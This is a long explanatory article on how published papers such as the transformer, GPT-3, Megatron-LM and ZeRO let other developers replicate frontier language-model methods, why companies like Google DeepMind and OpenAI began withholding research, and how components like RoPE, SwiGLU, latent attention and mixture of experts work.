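# Published papers that let followers replicate frontier AI methods

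## What the papers were and what it means to replicate a method

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a passage, calculates how probable each possible next word is, adds one of the likely words and repeats the process with the longer passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Between 2017 and 2022 a few companies, chiefly Google, its sister company DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, published most of the methods for building them. Other developers used those methods to build their own models, and several, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, let anyone download them.

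### Building a language model

The work starts with text, mostly from the web. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The developer also has to clean the text. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), an Nvidia project on training large models, combined Wikipedia with collections of news, stories and web pages, then removed documents shorter than 128 tokens and near-duplicates, which left 174 gigabytes.

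Next the developer chooses an architecture, the fixed sequence of calculations that turns a string of tokens into a prediction of the next token. These calculations use parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Nearly all large language models now use some version of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced at Google for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their larger version had 213 million parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, which OpenAI described three years later. The developer must also choose hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't change, such as the number of layers and the size of each training step.

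Then comes pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The parameters start as random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. An algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly, in the direction that makes the token that really came next more probable. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For a text of T tokens it is

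loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

that is, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect foresight would bring it to zero.

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers, and the total grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight chips, each of which they estimated could do 9.5 trillion operations a second, for a total of about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Ben Cottier (2022), in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, gives a figure of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. That is about 14,000 times as much.

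A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip, because its parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes and the best AI chip of 2022 held 80. Megatron-LM described one way around this, and Microsoft's *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) described another. Developers also have to decide how to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more training text. OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 addressed that choice.

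A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Post-training is the later training that makes it follow instructions, reason or use tools. For FLAN (2021), Google further trained a pretrained model on many tasks written as instructions. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. Google's chain-of-thought prompting (2022) needed no extra training. The researchers put a few worked examples with the reasoning spelled out into the model's input, and the model then wrote its own intermediate steps before its final answer.

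The developer ends up with a file of parameters. If anyone can download the file, the model is open-weight, whether or not the data and code are also public. If outsiders can use the model only through the developer's products or interface, or not at all, it is closed.

### The main papers, 2017 to 2022

| Date | Work | Developer | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | The transformer, by Vaswani and colleagues | Google | Architecture, hyperparameters, hardware and training time, with a link to the code |
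| September 2019 | Megatron-LM, by Shoeybi and colleagues | Nvidia | A way to split each layer's calculations across chips, with the training code |
| October 2019 | ZeRO, by Rajbhandari and colleagues | Microsoft | A way to stop chips from holding duplicate copies of the same training state, with a free software library |
| January 2020 | Scaling laws | OpenAI | Formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute |
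| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Architecture, main hyperparameters, mix of data and total compute, and what a model of that size could do |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | A recipe for turning existing datasets into instructions |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | Google | The worked examples themselves, and the gains on reasoning problems |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | The steps of RLHF for a language model, and the guidance for the people who rated answers |
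| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | A revised rule for dividing compute between model size and training tokens |

Some of these papers introduced a new procedure. The scaling laws and Chinchilla mainly showed developers how to get more out of procedures they already had. Megatron-LM and ZeRO are engineering work. All of these count as methods because a developer who lacks one has to work it out or do without it.

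The papers also differ in how complete they are. Vaswani and colleagues trained on standard public translation datasets, so a university group with eight chips could have repeated the work in a week. They also reported results for more than a dozen variants, which showed readers which choices hardly mattered. Learned markers of word position, for instance, did about as well as the fixed ones in the main design. A follower, meaning a developer that builds a capability after another has shown it, did not have to repeat those experiments. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-3, publishing the design but withholding the weights and the software it had written for training. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also withheld the size, the architecture and the data.

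### How a method reaches a follower

Cottier worked out a typology of such transfers in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study that he carried out mostly in the summer of 2022. He compared nine models, GPT-3 among them, and consulted about thirty people, roughly half of them with experience in building language models. By diffusion he means the spread of trained models, code, datasets or algorithms from one actor to another, and he distinguishes four mechanisms:

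- Open publication: the owner makes the thing available.
- Replication: someone trains a model from random parameters with an identical architecture and gets within two percentage points of the original on the same tests.
- Incremental research: someone makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two actors arrive at the same idea independently.

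He left out leaks and espionage, because they did not seem to have played a part up to then.

The study defines replication strictly. By its definition, the first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper and only just met the two-point threshold, which Cottier acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. DeepMind had finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, after seven months, but the study classes it as incremental research because it was larger and had a different design. The study therefore supports an estimate of either seven months or nearly two years for OpenAI's lead, depending on whether Gopher counts.

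The wider sense of replication is the useful one for judging whether secrecy works, because a company that withholds a method wants to know when a rival will have something as good, not whether the rival's model has the same number of layers. In this sense, replication means building a system of comparable capability with one's own training run, whether from a paper, from a partial description or from only knowing that the method works. This includes Cottier's categories of incremental research and exact copying. Running a downloaded model doesn't count, because it involves no training.

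Followers can start with very different amounts of information. With a full publication like the transformer paper, they have little left to do except get the chips and run the code. A partial description leaves gaps, and filling them takes compute, because the usual way to find a missing hyperparameter is to train several small models with different values and see which does best.

Released code settles many points that a written description leaves open. Shoeybi and colleagues made only a few changes to an ordinary transformer written in PyTorch, a free programming library, and published the training and evaluation code with the paper, so anyone who already used PyTorch could use the method without new tools. Rajbhandari and colleagues put ZeRO into a free library called DeepSpeed. They reported that it could train a model of 13 billion parameters without splitting the model itself, while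 the standard PyTorch tool ran out of memory at 1.4 billion. Both releases reduced the rare engineering skill a follower had to hire, though followers still needed their own chips.

Releasing a model's weights gives others the finished capability. Rethink Priorities estimates that a user could run one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model similar to GPT-3, for a day and produce 150 million English words for about $240 in compute. Training such a model cost millions of dollars. Users can also adapt the model with further training. But the weights don't show them how to pretrain a stronger model, which requires a method, data and hardware, so the number of open-weight downloads is a poor measure of how many developers could build the next model.

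A follower can also use distillation, which means collecting answers from a stronger model, usually through the interface that paying customers use, and training its own model on them. This does not require knowing how the stronger model works, so a developer cannot prevent it just by publishing nothing. When an open-weight model catches up quickly with a closed one, its developer may have rediscovered the method or may have trained on the closed model's answers, and test scores alone are not enough to tell which.

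Finally, a follower may have only the demonstration that something works. Cottier concluded that this was the main thing Google and DeepMind lacked before GPT-3. Both already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they did not know how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. His evidence for this is thin, since he had little inside knowledge of either company's plans, but the claim fits the order of events.

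A company that stops publishing deprives followers of its papers and code. If it sells access to the model, though, it still shows what is possible, and customers can collect the model's outputs. Followers also don't depend on any single release. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the gradual accumulation of public datasets, smaller models, software tools and scattered details of method that lets outsiders reproduce a large model its owner never released. His main example is GPT-3. OpenAI never released the weights, but in 2022 a developer could take the architecture from OpenAI's paper, the training software from Nvidia and Microsoft, and part of the data from volunteers.

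### Two questions about publishing and withholding

How much of the progress of open-weight models came from these papers? Did followers progress more slowly because companies began to withhold methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023 and its reasoning model o1 in 2024?

It is hard to tell whether followers needed a published paper, or whether withholding one slowed them down. When a Chinese open-weight model uses a transformer and its developers cite Google, it is easy to show that the model builds on Google's paper. It is harder to show that the paper was necessary, because another group might have published something similar a few months later. The natural way to measure the effect of withholding is the lag between the best closed model reaching a level of capability and the best open-weight model reaching it. But that lag can be long because followers couldn't get enough chips, or short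 because they trained on a closed model's outputs, and secrecy wouldn't be the explanation in either case.

The answers matter for a dispute about AI safety. Some people hope that the risks of very capable models will stay manageable if the leading developers test for longer, delay releases and keep dangerous methods secret. Leaders can slow followers down by withholding papers if the followers depend on them. But if a demonstration is enough for followers to rebuild the same thing, the leaders' caution delays it only until they do. Any longer delay requires rules that also bind the followers, or a limit on something they cannot rediscover, such as chips.

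Rethink Priorities takes a middle position. Cottier found that lack of access to compute had held followers back the most, followed by lack of expertise. He also thought compute was the easiest input to govern, so he would put most of the effort there. He still wanted the leading developers to discuss privately which insights to keep back, though he guessed there was only a 20% chance that such talks would lead the top companies to publish one fewer insight a year as important as Chinchilla.

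Withholding papers also has drawbacks. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier grants that wider access lets outsiders scrutinise the leading companies and gives safety researchers something to work on. He thinks the spread of AI methods does more harm than good by default, but says he has not reasoned this through. He also notes that the leader learns from published work, because no single company is likely to be first with every insight it needs. If every company stopped publishing, the front-runners would therefore slow down as well as the followers. People who want more time would welcome that, but a company in a race would not.

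His case studies provide little evidence about withholding as much as OpenAI did with GPT-4, because in every one the developer had published the model's architecture, hyperparameters and training process. As late as November 2022, he was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

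## Why companies published their methods, and why several stopped

A company that publishes a training method gives its rivals the results of research it paid for in salaries and computing time. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI all published such methods between 2017 and 2022, for business as well as scientific reasons. Several of those reasons became weaker once language models began to earn substantial revenue.

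### What companies gained by publishing

Recruitment is the best-documented reason companies published their methods. Deep learning, the technique behind language models, developed largely in universities, where a researcher's standing depends on published papers. According to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), big technology companies spent a decade luring academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. Permission to publish is valuable to researchers because published work builds a reputation that other employers can see, so a company that forbids it has to offer something else instead.

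People hired on those terms brought academic habits with them. Scientists are expected to report their settings and compare alternatives so that strangers can check their results. The comparison of transformer variants that so helped Google's competitors was ordinary academic practice.

Companies that published their methods could hope for free improvements in return, because university researchers extended the work and the companies could use the results. Albergotti illustrates the value of outside work with a type of computer processor called RISC. IBM conceived it in 1975, saw no business use for it and set it aside. Five years later, researchers at Berkeley found out about it and spent years developing it with government money. RISC-based processors now run in practically every smartphone. Outsiders may develop what an inventor neglects, though the inventor doesn't necessarily profit.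 Google did get something back for publishing the transformer. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, then published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, which Google's researchers could read.

Some companies also sold complements, which are products that customers want more of when something else becomes cheaper or better. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, and Microsoft rents out computers in its cloud. Both stood to gain if more developers could train large models, and Megatron-LM and ZeRO made that easier. Google made most of its money from advertising, so a competitor's better translation model did little harm to its business. These motives are inferred from what the companies sold, which is weaker evidence than a recruiter's promise.

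Patents offered AI companies little protection. A drug company can publish a new molecule and still use a patent to keep rivals from selling it. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026) reports that, according to people in the AI industry, Google patented part of the transformer and the whole sector used it for free anyway. But weak patents alone are not a reason to publish, because a company must still choose between the reputation it gets from a paper and the head start it gets from secrecy. Which is worth more depends on the market.

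Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a head start in language models didn't seem to be worth much. Albergotti argues that its release changed that. A year or two before he wrote, technology companies had wanted to show off their science. In February 2024, when he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. This explanation fits the timing better than the others. Researchers still wanted to publish after 2022, and patents were as weak as before, but companies had more to lose by helping a competitor.

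### OpenAI's promise and its early reservations

OpenAI had reasons to be less open long before it had a product to protect. It started as a non-profit in December 2015. Fortune (2015) described its founders as concerned that commercial interests guided research at big technology companies, even when those companies published it. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

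About three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, its research director Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and other founders in response to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so fast that nobody has time to react. He argued that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one. So it would make sense to become less open as the technology came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

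OpenAI (2024) released this exchange while Musk was suing the company, so it chose the email to suit its defence. The main text of its post cuts Sutskever's sentence short. UPI (2024) quotes the rest, in which he adds that sharing everything is the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". This is good evidence for the recruitment motive because he wrote it at the time, in private, to people who didn't need a flattering explanation. It also shows that at least one founder saw openness as temporary from the start.

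OpenAI soon had a financial reason as well. It says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. As a non-profit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Investors who put in billions expect a return, which is harder to promise if competitors can read how the product works.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI gave only safety as a reason to publish less. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It published the GPT-3 paper two years later. When it withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counted, since both are reasons to keep the same things secret.

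### After ChatGPT

Albergotti found in February 2024 that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Google had shared little about how Gemini, its most advanced family of models, worked, and OpenAI released very little about its best work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told him it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception, as it published research and let people download its Llama models.

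Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Albergotti that big technology companies were still publishing many papers, but that the papers were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. The number of papers can therefore stay high while the ones followers most want to read disappear. Josh Albrecht, the technology chief of the start-up Imbue, said the change had dampened academic research. He also pointed out that most of the largest AI companies were building on work from Google or universities.

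Google DeepMind, which Google formed by merging DeepMind with its main AI research group, is the most detailed example of a company tightening its publication rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth releasing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look worse than other models. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said.

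DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to advancing research while balancing that against its strategic and competitive interests, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The rules still allow a good deal of publishing. The embargo delays a paper by six months, and a follower who needs longer than that to assemble chips and data may lose little. Vetting can restrict followers more, because a paper that isn't approved is never published. The reluctance to embarrass Gemini protects sales rather than methods, since a competitor would learn little about how to train a model from an unflattering comparison.

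### Did DeepMind lose researchers because of it?

If companies published partly to attract researchers, those that stopped should find it harder to hire and keep them. DeepMind looks like a test case. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

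In the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio was about two to one. Its share of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki found for a major AI developer in any region. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

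The pattern of where researchers went doesn't fit that explanation well. Of those who left in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish would have had little reason to choose OpenAI or Anthropic, which was already withholding its capabilities research in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and only 3 at Meta, even though Meta had been the most open of the large American developers.

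Specialists in language models and systems that handle images as well as text made up 19.2% of the people leaving DeepMind but only 15.6% of new arrivals. The company was gaining people in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo covered generative AI, so this is roughly the pattern one would expect if it drove people out, but language model specialists were also the people rivals most wanted. DeepMind lost scientists outside that field too. Of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, 13 have left since publication.

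Nolan spoke to three current and two former employees, who mentioned cash-heavy offers, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. A former engineer complained that people had joined a research laboratory and then had to build products. Publication rules are at most part of that complaint.

So the data show a coincidence in time, though secrecy may have done a little harm. Better evidence would come from checking whether researchers whose papers DeepMind held back left sooner than colleagues whose papers it released. Anthropic's figures suggest that a company can now recruit very well without publishing its best methods, if it offers money, shares and work near the front of the field. Sutskever expected the recruitment argument for openness to hold only in the short and perhaps the medium term, and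 by 2026 it seems much weaker.

### How much do AI companies publish now?

In 2026, Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, with little disclosure of how their developers trained them. Anews reported the finding, citing the news site Axios. One would expect this pattern if companies consider how valuable a secret is before giving it away, since the developer of a mediocre model has little worth keeping secret.

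In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis released a study of all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than a billion dollars) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They looked for papers with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually go to whoever did most of the work or led it. According to Grasso, they found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints.

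Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports the main results:

- 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, had no qualifying paper.
- 24 companies had at least one paper with more than 200 citations.
- The 16 most prolific companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone received 39.4%.
- In 2025 the unicorns led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, about one in a thousand.
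- A company's valuation had almost no correlation with its number of papers (0.017).

The study, which had not been peer reviewed, does not prove that AI companies have stopped sharing their work. It counts academic papers and preprints, so it misses blog posts and technical reports on companies' own websites, as well as code and datasets released elsewhere. Many start-ups now announce their work this way because peer review can take months. The sample also leaves out Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta because they are publicly traded. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia produced six of the nine main works of 2017 to 2022. Companies that never published anything also can't be said to have stopped, and many of the 317 presumably use AI methods in their products without developing new ones.

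The valuation figure is the most useful for understanding motives. The three researchers infer from it that investors almost entirely ignore a company's scientific record. If so, a start-up that publishes has to benefit in some other way, such as by gaining recruits, users or sales of another product.

### Why Chinese developers kept publishing

Grasso notes that the same study found Chinese companies published more steadily than American ones. Several Chinese companies also give away model weights, which the large American developers mostly do not do with their best models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the strategies behind this. Hugging Face hosts open models for download, so it has an interest in presenting openness as a success, but the account is specific enough to be useful.

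Alibaba has the clearest commercial motive. It sells cloud computing, and it has combined its Qwen models with its own chips, platforms and applications. By mid-2025 other people had built more than 113,000 models on top of Qwen, compared with about 27,000 for Meta's Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek. Running these models requires computers, which Alibaba wants to rent out. There is better evidence for this complement motive at Alibaba than at Nvidia or Microsoft.

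Baidu, a Chinese search company, had favored closed models before it released its Ernie 4.5 series openly. It too sells other products, including its Kunlunxin chips. Its reversal suggests that competition also pushes companies to open their models, because when competitors give away good models, customers will pay for a closed one only if it is clearly better.

DeepSeek and Moonshot are start-ups without a large cloud business, so their reasons must differ from Alibaba's. Publicity is a plausible one. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, put DeepSeek's technology into its main consumer products. Many observers called Moonshot's Kimi K2 another "DeepSeek moment", and market reports say the company had raised about $500 million by the end of 2025. The money may have come for other reasons, but Moonshot, which few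 people abroad had heard of, got developers around the world to try its work without an advertising campaign. Papers bring publicity too, as released model weights do. ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team wrote most of the popular papers on Hugging Face.

Followers also have less to lose by publishing. If OpenAI already has a better method than DeepSeek, it learns little from DeepSeek's paper. Other followers benefit most. For example, once open models offered strong reasoning at low cost, Chinese companies such as Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan began to train and release their own models.

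Government support has also contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), but it was not the only cause and is not guaranteed to last. Stanford HAI is unsure whether the companies can turn downloads into lasting income. Their openness could therefore change with their circumstances. A Chinese developer that took a clear lead, or that lost its state backing and had to charge for its models, would have much the same reasons to withhold its methods as Google had after 2022.

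### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay with figures for how well the company's models predict text. OpenAI could easily have kept these figures private. Pachocki gives a log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce important results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7.

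Pachocki's essay contains measurements and a proposal, but does not describe the methods that brought the loss down, such as the architecture, training data or settings. He attributes a steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, but this explanation is too general for others to copy. Outsiders cannot run the same test on other models because the test text is OpenAI's internal code. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

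Pachocki's stated purpose is safety. He wants developers to agree on limits for perplexity and other measures that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, though he set no first limit and no date. This is close to what OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter, that it would share less of its research and more work on safety and standards.

He concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and they do contain a hint for followers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores barely change in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improve sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be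 an artefact of the measurement, and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could also have distorted it. If the curve is right, though, competitors who had given up on large gains in pretraining now know that OpenAI found some, but still have to work out how.

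## The transformer and the published parts of today's open models

Google's transformer paper gave followers a complete method, which OpenAI's perplexity figures did not. Developers of open-weight models still build on it nine years later. They have since added or replaced about a dozen parts, nearly all from published work. These parts came from Google, OpenAI, universities, Chinese companies and, in one case, a small group of researchers who released their work as code and a blog post.

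### How the transformer works

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The smaller model that Vaswani and colleagues trained used 512 numbers per token. The later calculations would otherwise ignore word order, so the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position using sine and cosine waves of different lengths.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer starts with attention, in which tokens collect information from one another. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. One token's query and another token's key together determine how much information passes between them, and the value is the information that passes. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

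Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. Softmax turns a row of these scores into positive weights that add up to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result for each token is the average of the values, using those weights.

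Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent and have a variance of one, their dot product has a variance of d. Without the division, when d is large, softmax would put almost all the weight on a single token, and training could barely adjust it. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel with different matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads with keys of length 64, which together took about as much computation as one full-size head.

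After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

In the 2017 model, W₁ expands the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, the maximum sets negative entries to zero, and W₂ shrinks the vector back to 512. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to their input, so each only has to learn a correction. Engineers call this running sum the residual path. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

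The original transformer was a translation system with one stack of layers for reading and another for writing. GPT and its successors kept only the writing stack. Its mask sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

Before the transformer, recurrent networks processed text in order. They kept a summary of the text so far and calculated each new summary from the previous one and the current token: h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)). A text of 1,000 tokens therefore took 1,000 steps in a row, however many chips the developer had. During training, a transformer has the whole text, so it can calculate the queries, keys and values of all 1,000 tokens at once. Because the mask hides later tokens from each position, one pass gives 1,000 predictions to learn from. Attention also connects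 the first token directly to the last, while a recurrent network has to carry the information through every step in between.

The trained model still generates text one token at a time. Attention also compares every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that attention took less computation than a recurrent layer as long as the text had fewer tokens than each token's vector had entries, which was usually true of sentences in 2017. Models in 2026 can take in a million tokens, and much of the later published work on architecture is about making such long inputs practical.

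### Normalization, SwiGLU and rotary positions

As dozens of layers add to a vector, its numbers can grow or shrink until training fails. Normalization rescales them. The original transformer normalized after each addition, computing Norm(x + Sublayer(x)), where Sublayer is attention or the feed-forward network. Pre-normalization rescales only the sublayer's input, computing x + Sublayer(Norm(x)), which leaves the residual path unnormalized from the first layer to the last. OpenAI used this order in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

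Pre-normalization makes training more stable, but *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it somewhat reduces performance and that the developers of GLM, a Chinese model, found it unstable above 100 billion parameters. Most developers use it anyway, since a failed training run is worse than a slightly weaker model.

RMSNorm is a simpler way to rescale. The earlier method subtracted the average of a vector's entries and then divided by their standard deviation. In 2019 Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich, at the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, left out the subtraction:

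RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean of x²).

Here g is a learned vector and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This takes less computation and works about as well. DeepMind used it in Gopher and Chinchilla.

SwiGLU changes the feed-forward network, so that one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂, with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

*TinyLlama* (2024), the report on a small open model, describes SwiGLU as a combination of the Swish function and an earlier method called gated linear units. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, published SwiGLU at Google in 2020. He had tried several combinations and kept those that scored well. He could not explain why they worked, and credited "divine benevolence". Followers could not have derived SwiGLU from theory, so his paper mainly saved them from having to run the experiments themselves.

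Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, replace the position vector that the original transformer added at the start. For a token at position m, RoPE takes the entries of the query and key in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle of m × θᵢ, where

θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d)

and i is the number of the pair, counting from zero. The dot product of two rotated pairs depends only on the difference between their angles. The score for a query at position m and a key at position n therefore depends on the distance m − n, wherever the two words stand in the text. Vaswani and colleagues had chosen their waves, with the same constant of 10,000, because they thought these would help the model learn relative positions. RoPE builds them in. Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published it in 2021.

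### Attention that needs less memory

To generate each new token, a model uses the keys and values of all the earlier ones. It stores them in a KV cache to avoid calculating them again. The cache grows with every token and every user, so it limits how many people one chip can serve.

Shazeer published multi-query attention at Google in 2019. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the cache by a factor equal to the number of heads but lowers quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues published at Google in 2023, is a compromise that divides the heads into groups, each sharing one set of keys and values.

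DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, or MLA, with its V2 model in 2024. The model compresses each token's vector h into a much shorter vector c and stores only that:

c = W_down h, k = W_K c, v = W_V c.

W_K and W_V can rebuild separate keys and values for every head from the stored vector c, but the model doesn't have to rebuild the keys. The score q · (W_K c) equals (W_Kᵀ q) · c, so the model can apply the matrix to the query and compare the result directly with c. RoPE would interfere with this shortcut because its rotation differs for every position, so DeepSeek keeps a small separate key for position information, which all heads share.

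Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers and 128 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes a number, the cache takes

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and stores 512 compressed numbers plus 64 for position in each, which comes to 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes.

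| Design | Numbers stored per layer and token | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B if every head had its own keys and values | 32,768 | 8.26 MB | 1,057 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B with grouped-query attention | 2,048 | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 with latent attention | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

Without grouped-query attention, the Llama model's cache for one long conversation would fill the memory of more than a dozen 80-gigabyte chips. DeepSeek-V3 needs about a seventh as much memory as Llama does with grouped-query attention, because latent attention reduces the cache of each layer by a factor of 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many layers.

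Developers have since shrunk the cache much further. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than its first model's. This excludes a small store of recent tokens that does not grow with the text. Some of the saving comes from storing each number in about four bits and reusing one layer's cache in other layers.

### Mixture of experts

In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token:

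y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest router scores.

Eᵢ is the output of an expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The model can thus have far more parameters for the same computation per token. Shazeer and colleagues at Google published this version in early 2017, before the transformer, and used it in recurrent networks. Google brought it to transformers in 2020 with GShard and in 2021 with the Switch Transformer, which sent each token to just one expert.

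Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens receives more training, becomes better and is then sent still more tokens, while the chips that hold the other experts sit mostly idle. To counter this, Google added a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but the penalty partly conflicts with the goal of predicting text.

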